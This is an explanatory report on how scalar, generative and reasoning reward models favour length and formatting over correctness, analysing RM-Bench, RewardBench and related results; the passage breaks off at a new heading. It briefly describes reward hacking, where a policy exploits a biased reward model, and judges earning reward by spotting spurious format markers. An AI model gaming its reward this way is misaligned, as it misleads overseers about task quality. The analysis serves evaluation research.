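# Scalar, generative and reasoning reward models on tests of style against substance

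## Three kinds of reward model and how each reaches a verdict

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. It stands in for human judges, who would be too slow and expensive to consult on millions of answers. Many reward models are known to favour a long, well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. This is a form of style bias, a systematic shift in verdicts caused by length, formatting or tone while the substance stays the same. Substance is whatever makes an answer right or wrong for its task, such as getting the facts right, reasoning logically, providing working code or refusing when it should.

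A scalar reward model (some papers say "discriminative") outputs one number per answer and writes no text. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, with little or no reasoning before it. A reasoning judge writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. Researchers hope that working through an answer's content will make the judge less influenced by its style.

### What reward models are for, and what they learn from

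The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for reward models: training a language model by reinforcement learning, choosing among finished answers, and filtering synthetic training data. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model under training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In selection, often called best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to the same question and the program returns the one with the highest score.

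In best-of-N sampling, a biased reward model can only pick a worse answer from those already generated. In reinforcement learning, it can lead to reward hacking, where the policy drifts towards whatever the bias rewards and earns more reward without getting better at the task.

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used one set with human ratings, one with labels taken from Stack Exchange upvotes, and one whose answers came from prompts designed to produce better and worse replies. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 pairs from users of Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, and warned that such data can contain spam, bot-written text and inconsistent judgements. Honest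 raters can also be misled. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Labels therefore record preferences that depend only partly on substance.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number as the score. Developers build one by replacing the layer of a pretrained language model that predicts the next word with a linear head, which converts the network's internal representation into the score. The head usually uses the representation at the last token, when the network has processed the whole answer. To compare two answers, a program runs the model on each and subtracts one score from the other.

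Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.127. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.127. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of, say, 3.1 has no meaning on its own. (For mathematics, where each solution is simply right or wrong, developers often train a classifier on single labelled solutions instead.)

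*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. That makes it easy to see how length earns weight. Take a toy reward model with one adjustable weight, w, which gives a long answer the score w and a short answer the score 0. Train it on 100 pairs, each with one long and one short answer, where raters chose the long answer 60 times. The share is realistic: in the Stack Exchange data of Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer won in 59.6% of pairs. The average loss is

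−0.6 log σ(w) − 0.4 log σ(−w)

At w = 0 the loss is 0.693 and its slope is σ(0) − 0.6 = −0.1, so training raises w until σ(w) = 0.6, at w ≈ 0.405. The loss falls only to 0.673, but a program that ranks answers by this score will now put the long one first every time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

A real reward model also uses other features, including some that track correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns c extra points and w stays at 0.405. A short correct answer then scores higher than a long wrong one whenever c exceeds 0.405, provided the network detects the error. If a single pass through the network misses an error in the fourth line of a derivation, both answers get the same credit for correctness and the longer one scores higher.

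Trained models behave much as the toy example suggests. Across the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer won in only 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs, but the correlation between length and the trained model's reward ran from 0.55 to 0.72. When they rebalanced the pairs so that length no longer predicted the label, accuracy fell on all three datasets. On one it fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so much of what that model had learned was apparently to favor length. Preference data can also favor formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which underlies many of the leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. Length and structure can still be useful evidence, since a longer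 answer may well contain more information, but they become a problem when a model keeps rewarding them even though the information is wrong.

### Generative judges

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It takes an instruction, the question, and one or two answers as input, and outputs text. In the simplest version, a developer prompts an existing chat model to grade, without training it further. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularized this practice under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". Other developers fine-tune the model for grading.

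A program can extract the model's verdict from its text, such as a final "A" or "B", or use the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gives a graded score much like a scalar model's, without adding a new output head.

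Judges also differ in how many answers they see at once. Pointwise judging scores one answer at a time, while pairwise judging puts two answers in the same prompt and returns the better one. According to Zheng and colleagues, single scores may miss subtle differences and tend to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so 16 answers need 16 scores or 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Pairwise judging also introduces a bias towards whichever answer comes first or second. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in only 65% of cases, on answers that were very similar. The standard remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judgements.

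A prompted judge has never had a Bradley-Terry weight on length, but it may still favour longer answers, because chat models usually go through reinforcement learning on human preferences before anyone uses them as judges. Recent measurements of this bias differ. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred expanded answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges, but it used only one benchmark and one grading rubric, and it warns against generalising. The safest reading is that the bias depends on the judge and on how the experimenter builds the pairs. Having the judge write its verdict in words does not by itself remove the bias.

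### Reasoning judges

A reasoning judge usually receives a prompt and two answers, just as a pairwise generative judge does. It writes at length before giving its verdict, and may solve the problem, draw up criteria, quote the answers and compare them. Most reasoning judges learn to do this, or at least get better at it, through reinforcement learning on preference pairs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, state the general objective. Call the whole written judgement j, the verdict inside it l̂, and the true label l. Training adjusts the judge to maximise

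E[ 1(l̂ = l) ], with j sampled from the judge given x and both answers

The bracket equals 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so the objective is the probability that a sampled judgement ends on the right letter. In practice, the judge writes several judgements for the same pair. Each gets a reward of +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The update makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely, including the reasoning in them. A penalty keeps the judge close to its starting point.

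This objective rewards only the verdict. A judgement that finds the arithmetic error gets the same +1 as one that counts bullet points if both end on the right letter. In the toy data above, a judge that always argues for the longer answer is right in 60% of pairs, for an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Guessing earns 0 on average, and a judge that checks the content and is right 80% of the time earns +0.6. Training therefore favours checking the content when the judge can do it well, but it still rewards choosing the longer answer when the judge can't.

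Reasoning judges are also trained on the same labels as scalar models, with the same flaws. Chen and colleagues found a crude flaw in the Skywork collection. About 30% of the data, mostly mathematics and code, came from a part in which all the rejected answers contained a marker from the chat format and the chosen answers did not. Any reward model could have learned to spot the marker, and a reasoning judge could have earned full reward for doing so, regardless of the reasoning it wrote first. Chen and colleagues dropped that part before training.

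### What the reasoning might be doing

One hypothesis is that reasoning brings in information about correctness that a single pass would miss, and that this information outweighs style. A competing hypothesis is that the preference for style persists and affects the verdict through the written justification, and that reasoning also makes the judge responsive to new cues, such as a statement in the answer that the work was checked.

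Zhang and colleagues offer an example that fits the hopeful hypothesis. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 plus two other services at $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. A fluent but wrong solution treats the two services as costing $10 together, prices the bundle at $8 and reports a saving of $42 instead of $34. A scalar classifier gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999. A judge trained to check solutions step by step gave it 0.0015, averaged over many sampled checks. The gap was smaller for a wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, where the scores were 0.827 and 0.438. Both examples are meant to illustrate the method, so they show what reasoning can do but not how often it does it.

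Chen and colleagues present one verdict as judgement by content, but length could also explain it. The question was about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning wrote criteria of relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and preferred a bare list of eleven symptoms. The full RM-R1 judge put accuracy first, at 40% of the weight, and preferred the other answer. That answer is also much longer, with an introduction, an explanation for each symptom and closing advice to see a doctor. The RM-R1 judgement also lists vision loss among the errors, although it is a known complication of the disease.

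Separating the two hypotheses requires pairs in which the correct answer has the plainer style, which the benchmark RM-Bench isolates. If the hopeful hypothesis is right, reasoning should raise accuracy on these pairs. If the sceptical one is right, verdicts should still change when only the style changes, and the judge should justify them with phrases like "more comprehensive". Both could be partly true, since reasoning may help a great deal with arithmetic, where the judge can check the result, and very little with open-ended chat.

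### Why the kinds are hard to compare

The three kinds of reward model differ in at least four ways besides how much they write, and each could produce a gap in accuracy that has nothing to do with reasoning.

The three kinds of model also differ in size. The scalar models that Chen and colleagues compare have 7 billion to 340 billion parameters, their own reasoning judges have 7 billion to 32 billion, and several of the generative judges are commercial models of unpublished size. Size also matters within a kind. *Think Twice* (2025) finds that small reasoning judges do worse than even the weaker scalar models, while the RM-R1 family does better only at larger sizes.

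Training data also differ. A scalar model typically learns from labels alone, whereas some RM-R1 judges are first trained to imitate several thousand pieces of reasoning from stronger commercial models. If such a judge is less swayed by style, the improvement may come from the stronger models' reasoning.

The models also differ in how much computation they need. A scalar model makes one pass per answer. An RM-R1 judge may write up to 8,192 tokens per pair, and Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the token budget. A developer can also average many judgements from the same judge, as Zhang and colleagues do with 32. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) treats the amount of computation as a serious obstacle and combines quick scoring with slower reasoning in a single model.

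A scalar model scores each answer separately, while a pairwise judge takes both as input. Having both helps the judge find the exact line where two solutions diverge, but it also makes their differences in length and layout more apparent and makes order effects possible.

The three kinds overlap. The LatentRM system in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) generates reasoning and then outputs a scalar score, so whether a model reasons does not determine the form of its verdict. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it also yields an implicit reward model, whose score comes from how much more probable training has made an answer. Liu and colleagues class these implicit reward models as discriminative, while the RM-Bench table of Chen and colleagues lists several of them as generative.

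## How style-substance tests are built and what a hard score measures

In early benchmarks for reward models, the better answer was rarely the plainer one. Their builders often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, which is easy but lets a reward model score well by recognising polished writing. For example, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) drew 100 of its 358 ordinary chat pairs from GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B.

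Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to remove that shortcut. They took both answers from the same model where possible and produced each in three styles. Researchers still test current judges on it, for example in *JudgeProfile* (2026).

### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

RM-Bench has 1,327 items: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. Each item has a prompt, a correct answer and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote almost all of the answers, but the errors arose in different ways.

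For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues collected questions of fact and had GPT-4o answer them. They then showed the model 23 examples of sentences with an error worked in, and had it corrupt its own answer in the same way. Human annotators checked that the original was right and that the error had gone in. (The paper's text reports 183 surviving chat items, while its table of statistics lists 129. The published chat scores fit 183.)

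For mathematics and code, several GPT-4o answers to each problem were checked against reference answers or unit tests. Each test pair contains one answer that passed and one that failed, so the errors are GPT-4o's own mistakes.

In 157 of the safety items, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct answer helps, and the wrong one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be over-cautious. In the other 284, the request is harmful and the correct answer refuses. The wrong answers to these requests come from an uncensored Llama model, so these are the only items whose two answers come from different sources.

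The last step is to produce each answer in three styles. GPT-4o's answers, which tend to be long and use Markdown headings, bold type and lists, serve as the most elaborate version. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to produce a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that text to produce a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version.

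One chat item is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a third answer, which repeats the error and adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. Using the right word raised the score by only 0.01 points, while the padding raised it by 0.19. In Bradley-Terry terms, these scores give the correct answer a probability barely above 50% of being better than the short wrong answer, and a 45.5% probability of being better than the padded one.

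### Easy, normal and hard accuracy

A program compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per item:

| Correct answer | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average over the three in which the correct answer is plainer. The overall figures give the four domains equal weight, so a chat item counts several times as much as a mathematics item.

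A reward model that judged only by style would always pick the more elaborate answer and choose at random when the styles matched. It would score 100 on easy, 50 on normal and 0 on hard. Its average would be 50, the same as random choice, so the average is a poor guide to style bias.

In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained two reward models on the same small base model. The standard one scores from the last token, while the other has extra modules that combine information from the whole answer. The model with extra modules had the higher RM-Bench average, 59.8 against 58.0, but its hard accuracy was only 21.1, against 34.7 for the standard model. Its easy accuracy was 92.2, against 79.1. Its style gap, which is easy minus hard accuracy, was therefore 71 points, compared with 44 for the standard model.

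Liu, Yao and colleagues published results in 2024 for 36 reward models, none of which wrote out a verdict. They tested scalar models, some with several output scores, and chat models scored through the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation (DPO). On hard accuracy, 26 of the 36 scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, with 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. The paper's abstract wrongly gives that 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models.

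### Separating sensitivity to substance from the pull of style

A low hard score can mean that a reward model misses errors, strongly prefers elaborate writing, or both. The three accuracies together are enough to roughly separate these two causes. The method below is this report's own approximation and is not part of RM-Bench.

Suppose that the correct answer's lead over the wrong one has three parts: a fixed amount d for substance, an amount b for style, and random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. When the styles match, the style part drops out and the lead averages d. When the correct answer is more elaborate, the lead averages d + b, and when it is plainer, d − b. The verdict is right whenever the lead is above zero, so

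easy = Φ(d + b), normal = Φ(d), hard = Φ(d − b)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The number d measures sensitivity to substance, and b measures the influence of style. Hard accuracy falls below 50% exactly when b is larger than d.

For the Skywork model, easy accuracy of 89.0% means d + b ≈ 1.227, and hard accuracy of 46.6% means d − b ≈ −0.085. Half the sum gives d ≈ 0.57, and half the difference gives b ≈ 0.66. Errors do affect the model's preferences, but style affects them slightly more. This calculation doesn't use normal accuracy, which can therefore serve as a check. The formula predicts 71.6%, and the real figure is 74.7%.

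Another scalar model, trained on votes from the 2023 Chatbot Arena, comes close to the pure style follower. It scored 87.0, 54.2 and 15.5, which gives d ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 1.07.

The pooled numbers are rough because the domains differ so much. For the Skywork model they look like this:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
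| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 1.75 | 0.24 |
| All four | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The pooled hard score of 46.6 is close to chance, but no single domain's score is near it. The model scored 93 on safety and averaged about 31 on the other domains. Safety items make up a quarter of the score but do little to expose style bias, because a refusal is easy to tell from instructions for robbing a bank, whatever the style. Without those items, the score shows the model's preference for elaborate wrong answers much more clearly.

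The formula also predicts too low a normal accuracy in every domain, by up to 7 points in chat. Two answers in the same style are probably more alike, which would leave less noise in the comparison than the formula assumes. Differences of a few hundredths in d or b are therefore not meaningful, but a difference as large as that between 0.24 and 1.02 is.

### High hard scores from a preference for short answers

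A negative b means that a reward model tends to score plainer or shorter answers higher. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model evaluated through its implicit DPO reward, got 57.5 on easy, 67.6 on normal and 69.4 on hard, which gives d ≈ 0.35 and b ≈ −0.16. Its hard accuracy is 23 points above the Skywork model's, even though it is less sensitive to substance.

The effect is clearest in mathematics. SOLAR scored 52.3 on normal, where the styles matched, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. It scored 60.0 on hard, where the correct answer was the plainer one, and 44.5 when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. The extra points on hard come from a preference for plain answers, not from better checking. A program that always picked the answer with fewer tokens could score close to 100 on hard. SOLAR's chat scores are more creditable, at 82.7 on normal and 80.3 on hard,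 both above the Skywork model's.

The three highest hard scores among the 36 models (69.6, 69.4 and 59.2) all belong to models that did better on hard than on easy. Ranking reward models by hard accuracy alone would therefore put models with a reversed style bias at the top. A reward model that ignored style would score equally on all three difficulty levels, so interpreting a hard score requires the easy score too.

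One possible explanation is that DPO's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer tends to score lower if the terms are negative on average. But DPO does not always produce this pattern. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared DPO and scalar models trained on the same four datasets, and the DPO models had higher average accuracy each time, by 2 to 5 points. When trained on HH-RLHF, the DPO model scored 53.6 on easy and 69.6 on hard, while the scalar model scored 69.2 and 49.7. When trained on Nectar, the DPO model had a style gap of 61 points, compared with 16 for the scalar model. The same labels can therefore produce very different style biases depending on the training method.

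### What changes along with the style

RM-Bench is meant to vary style and hold substance fixed, but it does so only approximately because its concise answers are summaries. In chat, the wrong answers shrink from an average of 406 tokens to 40, and a summary that short must leave things out. A summary can drop the working that shows why a correct answer is correct, or part of the error in a wrong one.

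One code item asks for a number to be rounded to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds 14.5 to 14 instead of 15. In the detailed version, the text also falsely claims that this function rounds halves away from zero. The concise version keeps the faulty code but drops the claim, so a reward model has fewer errors to detect. Liu, Yao and colleagues describe checking the answers before they were rewritten, but don't describe any check afterward.

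GPT-4o also changed the content when it removed the Markdown, although its instructions prohibited this. Correct safety answers fell from 385 tokens to 172, a much larger drop than removing heading marks and asterisks would cause. In the item about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the correct answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the Geiger counter, but the plain version mentions none of them.

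This affects what a wrong verdict on a hard pair means. A 400-token chat answer with one false term may well give a reader more true information than a 40-token answer with no false terms. RM-Bench counts a preference for the longer answer as an error because it ranks correctness above everything else. That ranking is sensible for a mathematics problem with one final answer but more debatable for an open question, where some of the preference that the formula above attributes to style may be a preference for extra information.

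The style change is also larger in chat than in code. The Markdown version of a correct answer is more than ten times as long as the concise version in chat, but only 1.3 times as long in code. A smaller b in code therefore does not show that a reward model is less sensitive to style there.

RM-Bench varies style only through length and Markdown, so none of its pairs are designed to differ in tone, confidence or claims of authority. Liu, Yao and colleagues point out that one of their reward models strongly preferred code without explanation, a bias that the benchmark does not cover. They add that reward models may favour stock phrases such as "think step by step". A judge with a small style gap on RM-Bench may still respond to cues like these.

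Chat accuracy on RM-Bench may overstate how well a reward model would catch the mistakes that a policy makes on its own, because the errors in the chat items are injected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried both natural errors and errors that models had made on instruction when they built a set of factual questions for *RewardBench 2*. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. RM-Bench's mathematics and code items do not have this problem, because their errors are sampled.

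### Whether RM-Bench predicts the quality of trained policies

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy is related to the behavior of the policy trained with it. They trained four scalar reward models, each on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and used each to train a 13-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy in chat depended less on style in a separate chat evaluation. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy correlated with policy performance at r = 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

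These correlations are weak evidence that RM-Bench is the better predictor. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three task areas. With 12 independent points, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, which mostly overlap. The points are also not independent, because each reward model appears three times. Liu, Yao and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, arguing that code answers tend to share a style. The reason is plausible, but choosing the measure task by task makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

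In a larger check, Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and also scored those reward models on several benchmarks. RM-Bench and RewardBench scores correlated at 0.98 across all 17, but much of that correlation comes from three very weak reward models that were part of a control with flipped labels. Among the other 14, the correlation is about 0.69, so the two benchmarks agree a good deal but not completely.

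The results for training were less encouraging. The three reward models with the highest RM-Bench scores, 70.1 to 71.2, produced policies that scored 54.5 to 56.4 on a set of standard tasks, up from 54.1 before training. Nine reward models with lower RM-Bench scores, 65.9 to 69.1, produced policies that scored 59.5 to 60.7. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the top three reward models coming from a different base model than the policy. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores also failed to predict the training results. But the same three reward models did best of all 17 in best-of-N selection, so an RM-Bench score is a better guide to choosing among finished answers than to training a policy from another model family. These comparisons use overall scores, so they don't show how well hard accuracy predicts style bias in a policy. The evidence on that still comes from the four reward models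 of 2024.

### What other benchmarks control for

LLMBar, the Chat Hard split of RewardBench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 often appear alongside RM-Bench. They cannot measure a style gap because none of them presents the same answer in several styles.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of the pairs, the wrong answer tends to look attractive by design. In the largest group of these, 134 pairs, a weak model wrote the correct answer and a stronger source wrote the wrong one in response to a similar but different instruction, so the wrong answer is often polished. To select the 319 pairs, the researchers had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most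 of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Experts agreed on the labels 94% of the time across the whole benchmark.

The labels in LLMBar are thus very clean, but the wrong answer mostly has the more attractive style, and there are no matching pairs in which the right answer has it. A judge that fails may have preferred the polished style or missed that the answer is off topic. The filtering also favors examples that ChatGPT judged incorrectly in 2023.

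Of Chat Hard's 456 pairs, 419 come from LLMBar and the other 37 are MT-Bench pairs with close ratings, so good results on both LLMBar and Chat Hard are not independent evidence. Lambert and colleagues describe the adversarial pairs as similar in style, which fits poorly with Zeng and colleagues' account of deliberately pairing a weaker writer with a stronger one in the largest group. A preference for plain answers may help on Chat Hard too. Among the 20 best open models on RewardBench, SOLAR had the lowest score on ordinary chat (81.6) and the second-highest on Chat Hard (68.6).

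In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to keep style out of the comparison. They sampled several GPT-4o answers to difficult questions and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A second model helped to remove answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. Since both answers in a pair come from one model, their styles tend to be similar, and JudgeBench resembles the normal comparisons of RM-Bench. It tests whether a judge can find an error in difficult material, but gives little evidence of whether the judge would still reject the wrong answer if it were more elaborate.

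The way a test is scored also affects comparisons between kinds of reward model. Tan and colleagues show each pair to a judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A pairwise judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders 25% of the time. A scalar model that assigned scores at random would get 50%, because the order does not affect its scores.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties, which covers questions with several equally good answers. The focus domain borrows LLMBar's idea of using answers to a slightly different question. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model so that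 they would be similar in general quality but only one would meet a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". In most of the other domains, the answers come from a mixed pool of models, so length and formatting vary with how those models write.

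## Benchmark results across the three kinds of reward model

In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a broad RM-Bench comparison of scalar models, generative judges and reasoning judges, including their own RM-R1 family. They ran many of the open models and took other scores from technical reports and leaderboards. The reasoning judges had most of the smallest style gaps. Later that year, however, a scalar model, which produces no written reasoning, overtook them all.

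### Style gaps in the 2025 comparison

The scalar models and generative judges below all date from 2024, so their scores are a historical baseline. The two RM-R1 judges date from 2025 and start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own reasoning model.

| Reward model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | d | b | b/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
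| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | generative | 85.6 | 73.7 | 56.5 | 29.1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | generative | 74.7 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 20.6 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-0806 | generative | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 24.7 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | generative | 83.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 18.4 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
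| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | reasoning | 80.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 20.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 7.8 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

As before, d estimates sensitivity to substance and b estimates the influence of style. Both are measured in units of the judge's noise, so both rise when a judge becomes less noisy, even if nothing else changes. The ratio b/d removes that effect, and a ratio above 1 means that style outweighs substance.

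The 7B reasoning judge and the 8B Skywork scalar model are about equally sensitive to substance (d = 0.59 and 0.57), but style influences the reasoning judge much less. The reasoning judge scores 21.5 points higher on hard pairs but 13 points lower on easy pairs, because it benefits less from favoring the elaborate answer. Although the d values are similar, the reasoning judge is 23 points better at mathematics, about 5 points worse at chat and 10 points worse at safety.

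The 32B judge is more sensitive to substance than the Skywork model and less influenced by style. It is also much better than the 7B judge at finding errors, but its style gap and b/d ratio are larger.

Four of the models in the table build on Llama 3.1 70B, which removes some of the differences in size and base model. Two of them, the scalar INF-ORM and the generative Skywork-Critic, also share much of their training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the models trained on the earlier Skywork preference data. They are almost equally sensitive to substance, but INF-ORM has a style gap of 47 points and Skywork-Critic has one of 29. Some of the reduction in style bias may therefore come from comparing two answers in one prompt, even without long reasoning. However, this is only one pair of models, and their training recipes differ in other ways.

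Reasoning does not guarantee a good score. JudgeLRM, a reasoning judge from 2025, averaged 64.7 on RM-Bench, lower than most scalar models in the comparison, and had a style gap of 18 points.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. INF-ORM beats the 32B RM-R1 judge on RewardBench, by 95.1 to 90.9, and on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, by 70.5 to 69.8. RM-R1 leads by 13 points on RM-Bench, and that lead alone gives it the higher average across the three benchmarks, 81.5 to 78.8.

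RewardBench may overstate how well scalar models perform. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, the preferred answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs often put the result in a LaTeX box, whereas the rejected ones put it after an "Answer" heading. A reward model can learn to recognize the box without checking any mathematics. INF-ORM scores 99.1 on RewardBench's reasoning questions but only 65.6 on RM-Bench mathematics and 56.8 on code.

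### Where the gains fall

The reasoning judges' advantage varies widely across domains. The first row below shows the highest score by any scalar model in each domain, so it combines results from several models.

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar score (2024 models) | 71.3 | 71.4 | 59.4 | 95.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro (2024) | 71.6 | 73.9 | 63.7 | 91.3 |
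| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B (2025) | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B (2025) | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

The distilled 32B judge beats the best scalar score by 20 points in mathematics and 15 in code, but by only 3 in chat. That 3-point difference is too small to rely on, because RM-Bench has fewer than 200 chat items and the standard error of a chat score could be as large as 3 or 4 points. Safety scores were already close to the maximum.

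One of the two 32B RM-R1 judges started as an ordinary instruction-tuned model and was trained on about 8,700 examples of written judgements. The other started as DeepSeek's distilled model, which had already been trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. The distilled judge scores 11.6 points higher in mathematics and 1.1 points lower in chat. At 7B and 14B, the distilled judge is 15 to 17 points ahead in mathematics and 3 to 4 points behind in chat.

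This suggests that reasoning helps most when the judge can work out the answer itself, for example by solving an equation and comparing its result with the two candidates. The judge can't derive whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement. It must have learned that in training, and longer reasoning helps only if it leads the judge to recall the fact.

Style bias in chat may have changed even though the chat average is nearly flat, because a model that follows style gains on easy pairs what it loses on hard ones. Chen and colleagues do not break down hard accuracy by domain, but their averages allow a rough lower bound for chat. An overall hard accuracy of 76.7 means that the four domain scores add up to 306.8. If the 32B judge did no better on hard pairs in mathematics, code and safety than its average for each domain, those three scores add up to at most 261.3, which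 leaves at least 45.5 for chat. The Skywork scalar model of 2024 scored 33.9 on the same hard chat pairs. The reasoning judge is therefore probably less affected by style in chat too, although it may still get more than half of the hard chat pairs wrong.

The results are reversed on RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, where INF-ORM scores 91.0 and the distilled 32B judge scores 80.3, even though most of the wrong answers are designed to look attractive. Training data may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues appear to flag the Skywork models for possible contamination on RewardBench, and INF-ORM was trained on the same data.

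### Branch-and-Rethink

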